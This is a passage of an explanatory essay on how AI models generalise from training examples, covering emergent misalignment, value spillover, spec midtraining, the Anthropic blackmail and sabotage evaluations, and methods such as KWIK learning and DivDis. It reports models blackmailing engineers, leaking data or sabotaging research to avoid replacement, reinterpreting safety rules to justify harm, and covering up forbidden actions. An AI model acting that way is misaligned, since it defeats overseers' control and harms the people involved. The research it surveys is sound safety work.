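Nadaf considered two explanations for why a model trained to give bad advice on one topic also behaves harmfully on others. The model may infer a character from its training examples, or the changes that help it give the bad advice may happen to alter its other behaviour too. To look for such a character, Nadaf ran the same answers through Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, reflected who was supposed to be speaking.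 The differences followed a common pattern across four unrelated subjects, before the model had received any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing that pattern from its activations. Harmful answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model made it give harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects also made the model more harmful than combining four separate effects would predict. This fits the idea that bad advice on several topics is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one.

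The evidence for the theory is still incomplete. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the intervention did not separate the character from the advice. The contrast between insecure code and code for teaching also almost disappeared in this model. The first step of training pushed the model slightly further towards harmful answers with the insecure examples than with the teaching examples, as the theory predicts. But by the end, models trained on the teaching examples gave harmful answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the insecure examples.

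*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation that became stronger during harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models caused up to 62% of their answers to be harmful, and steering misaligned models away from these features nearly eliminated the misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written documents that contained such features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same documents did. A possible reason is that only the answers are evidence about the assistant, since a nasty document is evidence about whoever wrote it.

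Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, where they argue that harmful behaviour spreads by similarity and not through a general evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in a model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts nearer the average drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Changing the format of the training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

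The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt, since Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best result from any layer of the network. Their comparison with models that were simply told to be evil is also less clear than it looks, because the average correlation of −0.08 for those models combines −0.66 in one with +0.69 in another.

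Li and colleagues have better evidence against one shared character. A model trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers 4.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations associated with harmful answers, the rate fell to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had simply activated the same evil character, the second removal should also have lowered the rate.

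Similarity to the training examples explains where the harmful answers appear better than why they are harmful. The insecure examples and the teaching examples contain the same code, and their requests differ by little more than a stated purpose, so similarity alone doesn't obviously explain why the first set makes GPT-4o praise Nazis and the second doesn't. If the model adopts a character mainly in contexts like those of its training, as Dubiński and colleagues observed, that would explain both findings.

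Inductive bias is another part of the explanation, since "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad medical advice and good advice about everything else". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrower rule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Tan's inoculated models show that a network can learn a much narrower lesson, but they needed an extra instruction.

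Some findings may reflect flaws in the experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misbehave by training it on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to stop the misbehavior, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and risky advice could make the model misbehave again. The length difference was unplanned, but it was the same kind of difference that the huskies and wolves were chosen to have.

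### What happens to the other 65 values?

Training a model to have a good trait can also change its other behaviour in unexpected ways. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to flatter users. Other researchers have found that training on some positive traits improves behaviour broadly. A developer who wants to instil a value therefore needs to know what else the training will change.

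Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, made the largest attempt so far to measure this. They reduced 211 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models to 66 distinct values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, and preferring reversible actions. They left out principles against the most extreme harms because models refused to write the opposing examples that the method requires.

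The team trained four open models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, using two methods. The first used 4,000 pairs of answers per value, in which one answer clearly followed the value better, and trained the model to make that answer more likely than the other. Public collections held enough suitable pairs for 49 of the 66 values. The second used 5,000 demonstrations per value, written by another model told to put that value above everything else. The team used the same 49 values for both methods so that it could compare them. This produced eight tables, one for each model and method, showing how training on each of the 49 values affected all 66.

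To measure the effects, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener with no time to research demands a plain yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, although the advice online conflicts. Another model scored how well each response followed a given value, and the average over all situations involving that value gave a score between 0 and 1. If a is the score before training and a′ the score after, the effect is

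G = (a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) ÷ a if it falls.

If a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the remaining gap to 1, so G is 0.5. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.45, it loses a quarter of its original value, so G is −0.25.

Training worked as intended on the chosen value, closing between 26% and 42% of the gap on average, depending on the model and method, but it also changed the model's adherence to other values. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on choices, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18, up or down, on any other value. In the largest drop, 0.79, training on one value removed most of the model's adherence to another.

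Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects without doing the training, using how similar the values' written descriptions were. They used a standard program to turn each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between the lists. This similarity had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real effects. Someone reading a constitution would apparently learn very little from its wording about which values support each other in training. The descriptions might have predicted more if the team had not already merged near-duplicate values.

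The team had each model write answers that followed a value and answers that went against it, and took the difference between them. These answers predicted the effects much better than the descriptions had, even when the same program measured the meaning of the text. The best methods used the model's activations while it processed the answers, and reached a correlation of 0.45. Any such method could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than the reverse.

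A correlation of 0.45 between two rankings accounts for about a fifth of the variation, so most of the spread remains unpredicted. But the effects were far from random, since the tables of effects correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when Liu and colleagues used the same training method on different models. The correlations between the two training methods were only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same model. What spreads seems to depend more on the form of the examples than on which of these models learns from them, which fits the format effect Li and colleagues found.

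The test may have shaped some of the results. Two values conflict in every situation, so a response that moves towards one usually moves away from the other, and some of the negative effects result from this design. One model, Qwen-3.6-27B, also wrote the demonstrations, generated the situations and scored the responses, so any peculiarity in how it interprets a value could appear in both the training and the scores.

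Developers usually train a model on many values together, and Liu and colleagues tested this on a small scale with 64 sets of six values. After training a model on each set, they gave it a conversation in which a reply violated those values and the user then said "Tell me more". Models followed their values more often when the six values had similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with similarity between the values' written descriptions was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance.

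## Does giving the reasons make a model learn the intended rule?

Most of the models in these experiments saw answers without explanations. In Tan's inoculated models, one added sentence determined which habit carried over, which suggests that an explanation can matter a great deal. A developer could use the same effect by telling a model why the examples are good.

The owner of the fridge could explain in one sentence that the point is to stop anyone getting ill. The lodger would then have grounds to keep a hard cheese two days past its date and to throw away the mother's old leftovers, although the six items settled neither case. In the smile example, eight lists of required attributes fitted the teacher's first two cases. If the teacher adds that a smile is good because it shows that someone is enjoying life, the learner can rule out the four lists that don't require being alive, whereas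 another example that fits all eight lists would rule out none.

### Learning the spec before the examples

Several developers, including OpenAI with its model spec and Anthropic with its constitution, write down how they want their models to behave and why. Developers usually teach such a document by fine-tuning a model on conversations in which the assistant follows it. A model can learn to imitate those conversations without learning the principle behind them, so *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching the principle first.

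Training starts from a base model, one that developers have not yet fine-tuned into an assistant. Another language model writes a large and varied collection of documents about the spec. In work of this kind, the documents look like blog posts, emails, research papers or forum threads, and each covers some part of what the assistant does and why. The base model trains on them the same way it trained on ordinary text. Researchers call this stage midtraining because it comes between the original training and fine-tuning. By the time the model trains on examples of the behaviour its developers want, it should already have learned the reasons for that behaviour.

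### Cream cheese or Brie

Li and colleagues tested whether documents could determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit the same examples. The examples were chat transcripts in which an assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. An assistant might have those preferences because it favours cheap and widely available things, because it favours American things, or without any broader preference behind them.

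The team wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

The models were then tested on topics unrelated to cheese. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly.

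A sceptic could still say that documents praising affordability will make a model favour cheap things whatever it later learns about cheese. To separate the two effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

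where T is how strongly a model shows the value in question. Suppose, with invented figures, that T is 0.50 with neither kind of training, 0.55 with cheese only and 0.60 with documents only. If the two effects simply add up, both together give 0.65 and the formula gives zero. If both together give 0.80, the formula gives 0.15, and the documents must have changed what the model learned from the cheese.

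Of the twelve results, one for each of six models on two values, six were clearly above zero, one was marginally above, and five were too close to zero to tell. Llama scored 0.16 for American values but −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo scored 0.01 for American values and 0.20 for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version once, whereas the original results averaged four training runs, and lacked some of the original data and scoring code. Documents seem able to change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but the effect is small and hard to predict for a given model and value.

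### Agents that face replacement

After the cheese experiment, which was a toy problem, Li and colleagues turned to a more serious one. In a test other researchers published in 2025, a model managing a company's email learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The team wrote a spec with such situations in mind. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge of its circumstances should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each fine-tuning example was a single question with an answer that followed the spec. The test was much more complex, because the model had to use tools and discover the opportunity for itself, and behaving well meant accepting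 its own replacement.

The table shows how often two Qwen models took a harmful action. The examples in the last two rows included written reasoning about the spec.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues ran their own tests of the released models, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 in the last row, and nearly the same figures as before in the row above it. The documents therefore lowered Qwen2.5's rate greatly, but in this second measurement they lowered Qwen3's only from 14% to 11%.

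Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every size, and Qwen2.5 reached the same result with about one-fortieth as many examples. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions then scored close to zero, so telling them apart would require a harder test.

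The documents also reduced the need to put reasoning in the examples. Models trained on the documents and then on answers without reasoning did better than models trained only on answers with reasoning. This could be useful because developers read a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions, and training a model to produce approved reasoning may make that check less reliable.

### Reasons or more rules?

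A spec that gives reasons is longer than a bare list of rules, so its advantage might come from the extra detail. Li and colleagues checked this with three specs that shared the same five rules. One stated only what each rule required. Another added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules to make the spec as long as the one with reasons. For instance, a rule against resisting replacement could come with an explanation of why people need to be able to replace an AI system, or be split into separate bans on self-copying, threatening staff and hiding messages. The team trained Qwen models on documents and examples for each spec, with the same amount of text for each.

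Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced harmful behaviour in the agent tests. This supports developers who rely on explanation as well as those who would rather write more rules. Subrules help by covering more cases directly, as extra examples do. Reasons can also help in a case that no subrule mentions, if the model can work out what follows from them. The comparison covered only one family of models and one kind of test, so it doesn't show which approach would work better for a complete spec.

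### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and had hardly any examples of an agent using tools. They think that where the examples gave no guidance, Claude fell back on what it had read about AI systems, including science fiction. In one test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

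The team first tried training on examples that closely resembled the tests. They generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to act unethically. Training Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. These figures are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

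To improve the answers, they then gave the AI an extra instruction while generating the transcripts, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, to act openly, and to object to unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. They removed the instruction before training. The AI still declined every time, but it more often explained why. In one transcript, an agent could alter performance data to escape an unfair comparison with another system. It reasoned that this would be falsifying records and decided to object through proper channels.

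The best set of these answers lowered misconduct to about 3%. Nearly tripling the training text, to 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), lowered it to about 1%. The AI also declined in the original transcripts, so the difference must come from how it explained itself or from some other change in the answers. The instructions also made the AI more open and deferential, so ethical reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

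Training on another set of examples reached the same 1% with only 3 million tokens. In these examples, a user asks the assistant what to do when breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal. The assistant gives careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, but it has no tools and does not face the dilemma itself. In a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on this advice also did better than those trained on the close examples.

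The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted an answer for each user, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the trained model's misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly better than with no such training. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the rewritten answers work because they teach ethical reasoning along with the right conclusion. They didn't report a version that gave the same advice without the reasons, so the improvement may also come partly from better conclusions.

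### Why a familiar test shows little

A model trained on thousands of transcripts of an AI refusing to blackmail anyone may have learned to act ethically, or it may have learned to refuse whenever a scenario includes both a threat to replace the AI and somebody's secret. Both rules fit all the training transcripts and produce a perfect score on a test made of similar scenarios, so the test can't show which rule the model learned. The held-back photographs in the tank story had the same weakness.

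The model trained on advice had no examples that put an AI in the test scenario, so it couldn't have passed by recognising the scenario. This makes its score better evidence that it learned something general.

Anthropic's released models differ in the same way. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the close examples, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. After such training, a low test score is also weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, so the test no longer works as a warning. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same tests without that training, but Kutasov and colleagues still could not rule out other scenarios in which it would do serious harm.

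### When documents made little difference

Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents could help without any examples aimed at the problem. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, then on ordinary chat transcripts. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

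Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much weaker effect. The researchers started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well, and a second copy on 230,000 in which it behaves badly. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries, and each set came to about 340 million tokens. A third copy wasn't trained on any of these documents. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety examples.

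On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy with good documents did best and the copy with bad ones did worst, as expected. This order mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy with bad documents usually did about as well as the one with good documents, and on one benchmark it did better. Both did at least as well as the copy with none. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the stories end. In tests of agents, the three copies' averages were too close to tell apart.

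| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Result in tests of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it | Examples that follow the spec | Large fall in harmful actions for one model, smaller for the other compared with examples alone |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, with stories of good AI behaviour | Ordinary chat transcripts | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
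| OpenAI | Accounts of AI systems choosing well or badly | Mathematics, coding and question answering, without safety examples | No clear difference |

Two differences between the experiments could explain their conflicting results. Li's documents helped the model interpret the examples that came next, while OpenAI's models saw no examples of safe behaviour for the documents to explain. Li's documents also described how the model itself should behave and why, whereas OpenAI's described what fictional systems did. OpenAI lists documents about a model's own spec among the things still to try.

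The stories in Anthropic's experiments also helped, so fiction alone can't explain the difference. The reinforcement learning may matter more, since Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference was decisive.

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on both documents and examples. They wrote a list of good traits, then generated documents about a world where Gemini has those traits and chat examples where it shows them. They tested the model on four kinds of situation that differed from its training, including one where it played a therapist whose client tried to make it endorse delusions. The chat examples helped in all four. The documents helped in most, and often added to the benefit of the examples.

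The team needed many weeks to get anything useful from the documents, and early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities. Some early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The best results came from a fuller description that explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, though the team didn't test whether the explanations caused the improvement.

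### What 164 examples can undo

Baines and colleagues tested how firmly documents fix the rule a model learns, using an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk could follow a charter that limits the choice to qualified crews and favours those with the fewest runs that year, or it could pick the cheapest crew. The team trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks that followed one rule or the other. Then they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same crew.

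In new cases where the rules disagreed, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is the same pattern as the cheese result, and the effect is very strong.

The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with contrast cases that favoured the other rule. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. When asked about the charter, the first model still described and endorsed it about as readily as before, so asking it to explain its principles would not have revealed the change.

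In one sense, the first model drew a reasonable conclusion. More than 8,000 examples did not show which rule was right, and the 164 that did all supported choosing the cheapest crew. A trainee clerk who saw only those decisions might also conclude that the charter was not meant to be followed. But a developer's real training data contains mistakes and rewards for the wrong thing, and a principle that a few such examples can override gives little protection against them.

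The documents protected the Qwen email agents somewhat better. Baines and colleagues replaced some examples that followed the spec with ones that violated it, then measured how often Qwen2.5 took a harmful action.

| Examples that violated the spec | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

At 20%, the model that had read the documents was back at 67%, about where it had been before any of this training. Documents and examples together worked better than examples alone at every level the team tried, but bad examples still had a large effect.

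Reasons would be most valuable if they taught a model behaviour that no example had shown. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples while keeping them in the documents. After reading the documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two clauses 53% of the time, up from 19%, and Google's Gemma, a smaller model, followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. Some of the documents showed clerks applying those clauses to particular cases. When the team replaced these documents with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank. Much of what the models learned from the documents therefore seems to have come from the examples in them.

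In another experiment, the team invented a programming language called Python 4, described eight of its rules in documents, and demonstrated four of them in later examples. As the number of examples rose from 0 to 1,024, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other four rules fell from 75% to 50%. After seeing programs that never used those rules, the model may have learned that it could do without them.

The effect also depends on the kind of training that follows. When the team used reinforcement learning on the ambiguous shipping cases instead of showing the model correct answers, a Gemma model that had read about the charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than one that had not. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

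These experiments used an artificial task, and the team trained most versions only once. Developers may also have better methods than the published ones. Anthropic has used its methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, but its interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, remains dissatisfied. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

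### Can a reason have rival readings?

People can understand a reason in more than one way. "Affordable" might mean cheap to buy or cheap over a lifetime. Either meaning would explain a preference for cream cheese over Brie, but they lead to different choices about an expensive pair of boots that lasts twenty years. The teacher who said that a smile shows someone is enjoying life didn't say whether consent and size matter. Taken strictly, that reason also conflicts with one of the teacher's examples, because the teacher marked the unsmiling adult bad, and an adult may enjoy life without smiling.

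Kripke's sceptic would say that explaining a rule never ends, because the words of each explanation can also be interpreted in different ways. Language models are trained on enough human writing to avoid the wilder interpretations. The remaining interpretations are ones a competent speaker might choose, but a speaker who stands to gain from a wrong one may choose it.

Li and colleagues found that models trained on the bare list of five rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action. The rate was 20% for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Adding subrules lowered it to 12% and 2%, and adding reasons instead lowered it to 2% and 0%. In these tests, reasons reduced reinterpretation more than subrules of the same length did, although a model could in principle twist a rule's purpose as easily as the rule itself. One explanation is that a reason specifies the harm the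 rule is meant to prevent, so an interpretation that allows that harm is plainly wrong.

A model can also understand a principle without applying it to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. To some extent, the models had learned the constitution as a set of facts about a character named Claude.

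A reason may not cover everything the teacher wanted, even when the learner applies it sincerely. The owner told the lodger that the point of clearing the fridge was to stop anyone getting ill. Limp celery makes nobody ill, so a lodger who follows that reason will leave it on the shelf, although the owner would have thrown it away.

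## Can a learner notice that its examples are ambiguous, and ask?

To ask a useful question, a learner first has to notice that its examples leave something open. A lodger who isn't sure about limp celery can ask the owner, and a one-word answer will settle what the six items and the reason for clearing the fridge did not. But a lodger who feels certain that the only point is to prevent illness will put the celery back without asking.

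In 2015 Soares described this as an open research problem. Given a set of labelled examples, a machine should identify the features about which they give little information, and ask people about those. But any set of examples gives little information about a vast number of features. Soares imagined a machine that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. Its programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy, human-shaped things need to have brains.

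A learner needs an inductive bias to choose good questions, just as it does to answer them. If everyone in the training photographs had a brain and stood in a light breeze, the photographs are equally compatible with either one mattering, so they give the learner no reason to ask about brains rather than wind. In the smile example, a learner that asked about every case on which the rules fitting the examples disagreed would have to ask about all 14 unseen cases, while one restricted to lists needed only three contrast cases.

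### Questions about the wrong idea

Asking can make things worse if the system has already learned the wrong rule. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with a version of the tank story in which the tanks stood in sunshine. The network has learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, so the borderline cases it shows its user are random pixels of medium brightness. The user, who doesn't understand what is going on, correctly says that none of them shows a tank. These answers teach the network to count only very bright pictures as tanks, which makes its mistaken rule more precise.

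A person looking at the same photographs might notice that they could be about tanks or about the weather, and ask which. The entry suggests some ways to detect this ambiguity in a neural network. The network could generate new pictures that satisfy its rule and check whether they look different from the real examples. If the rule is about brightness, a blank white picture satisfies it but looks nothing like a photograph of a tank, so the photographs must have something else in common. Or engineers could block the rule that the network has learned, train it again, and see whether it finds another.

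A commenter on the entry thought that a fairly sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about a doubtful picture, which would make the problem one of motivation. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't rely on having already solved that problem. Soares had also expected that a machine with a good model of people might work out that they care more about brains than breezes. Current language models can certainly do that, but designing a system to use such knowledge in the right way is a further task.

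### Saying "I don't know"

In active learning, the learner keeps every rule that has done well so far, finds or constructs a case on which those rules disagree, and asks a person for the verdict. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) recommends this as a starting point. For example, a person's label for a photograph of a tank in weather previously seen only without tanks would eliminate either the tank rule or the weather rule.

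Most guarantees for active learning assume that the learner can already draw on the same source of cases in training that it will meet in use. Taylor and colleagues point out that the learner itself can make this assumption false. For example, an army that hears about a tank detector will start to disguise its tanks.

In the framework of *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), cases can arrive in any order, and an opponent may even choose them. For each case, the learner must either give the right verdict or say "I don't know", and a single wrong verdict counts as failure. The learner is told the answer only when it says "I don't know".

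The simplest method starts with a finite list of rules. When a case arrives, the learner works out the verdict under every rule still on the list. If the verdicts all agree, it gives that verdict. If they differ, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct verdict, and removes every rule that got the case wrong. Each time, this removes at least one rule, so a learner that starts with |H| rules outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. It never gives a wrong verdict if the intended rule was on the original list.

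Suppose a bar has ten regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he comes, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner knows this but not who the two are, and wants to predict each evening whether there will be a fight. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner will have to say "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings, even though ten regulars can form 1,024 groups.

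Unlike the sample-size formula, this guarantee holds even when future cases don't resemble past ones. After a million photographs of ordinary adults, a learner that still had eight lists, all requiring a smile, would answer "I don't know" to its first molecular smiley face.

A learner that only guesses may never find its mistake. In one of the framework's examples, a traveller must find the cheapest route through a network without knowing the prices. The traveller tries a route that costs 13, guesses prices that fit what it has paid, and calculates that the alternatives cost 14. It then takes the first route forever, though one of the alternatives actually costs 12. A traveller that separates what it can deduce from what it has guessed would notice that it has no information about one stretch of the cheaper route, and would try that route.

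A learner that must never be wrong can need to ask an enormous number of questions. Suppose the rule is a list of required attributes, drawn from forty. A learner that is allowed mistakes can say "bad" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most 41 times. If no mistakes are allowed, it may have to say "I don't know" a million times or more, because it can learn very little from a bad case. For example, a case that lacks twenty of the attributes is good only if the list is drawn entirely from the other twenty, so learning that the case is bad rules out at most about a million of more than a trillion possible lists.

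If wrongly rejecting something does no harm, the learner that makes 41 mistakes is better. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these extremes, which can ask fewer questions by accepting some mistakes.

The method also fails without warning if the intended rule isn't on the list. The learner that wrongly rejected the smiling snowman had only one candidate rule left, so it would not have asked. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxed the requirement that the list include the intended rule, but according to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed can then grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the rules are simple weighted sums. In 2016, efficient methods existed only for sets of rules that were small or simple, far more limited than those a neural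 network can express.

### Two networks with the same mistake

A neural network doesn't keep a list of rules, so engineers often train several networks on the same examples and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. This detects some ambiguity. For example, the 50 image classifiers that D'Amour's team trained disagreed on pixelated photographs. But it misses cases where every network learns the same wrong rule. Networks tend to learn whichever feature separates the examples most easily. If that feature is the background, they will all learn it and agree on the pictures they get wrong.

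Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one collection of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it would be if models made their mistakes independently.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) deliberately trained networks to disagree. One of their motivating cases was a collection of chest X-rays of people with collapsed lungs. Many of these patients already had a thin drain in the chest, so a classifier could learn to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs. It would then do badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

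The DivDis method uses one network with two or more outputs, called heads, which each make their own prediction. Training pushes every head to get the labelled examples right. It also pushes the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled set of pictures to be statistically independent, so that knowing one head's prediction doesn't help in guessing another's. Requiring opposite predictions would not work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and reverse its answer.

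If all the labelled cows stand on grass and all the labelled camels on sand, one of the program's two classification heads may learn to classify by the animal and the other by the ground. The program then finds the unlabelled pictures the heads disagree on most, such as a cow in a desert, and asks a person to label a few. It keeps the head that gets more of these right.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, while the unlabelled set also contained waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

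| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained in the ordinary way | 34.8% |
| The same, with labels used to choose the better network | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that asking a question achieves little if the learner has no good alternative to choose. The labels were used to pick the better of two networks, but both had the same bias and neither did well. DivDis produced networks that differed more usefully, and a few labels were enough to choose between them. On this and a similar task, DivDis with four labels did better than two other methods that retrained a network with 128 labels.

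A person can sometimes choose a head without labelling anything new. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Lee and colleagues used a standard tool to highlight the part of the picture each head relied on. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so someone who knew the labels were about vehicles could choose the right head after looking at one training picture.

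DivDis depends on already having unlabelled pictures in which one feature appears without the other, such as a waterbird on land. A collection of ordinary portraits contains no molecular smiley faces, so the heads would have none to classify differently.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong has pursued a similar idea, which he calls concept extrapolation, since 2020. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares it to how scientific concepts change. For example, inertial mass was a Newtonian concept, and after Einstein physicists had to decide what corresponded to it. An old concept may have one natural successor or several, and a machine that finds several should ask people which one they want.

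Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tried this on the tank problem. According to *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, the company's program found that brightness could explain the labels, then found a second, very different explanation. The unlabelled pictures on which the two explanations disagreed most then showed a person what the ambiguity was.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) compares DivDis with a later version. DivDis pushes its heads toward independent verdicts, which works best when the two rules are unrelated in the new cases, usually meaning that they disagree on about half of them. It works less well when the rules rarely disagree, because it pushes the heads to disagree on cases where both rules give the same verdict.

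ACE needs only a minimum for how often the rules disagree. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a minimum of 10%, it picks the 100 on which the heads' predictions already differ most and trains the heads to disagree more strongly on only those. In tests averaged over six data sets, ACE with a 10% minimum did best when the rules disagreed on 10% of the new cases. A 50% minimum did best when they disagreed on half or more, but did poorly when they disagreed on less than half. So someone still has to estimate how often the rules will disagree. Daniels and colleagues proposed a way to infer this from unlabelled data, but they had tuned the cut-off with knowledge of the right answer.

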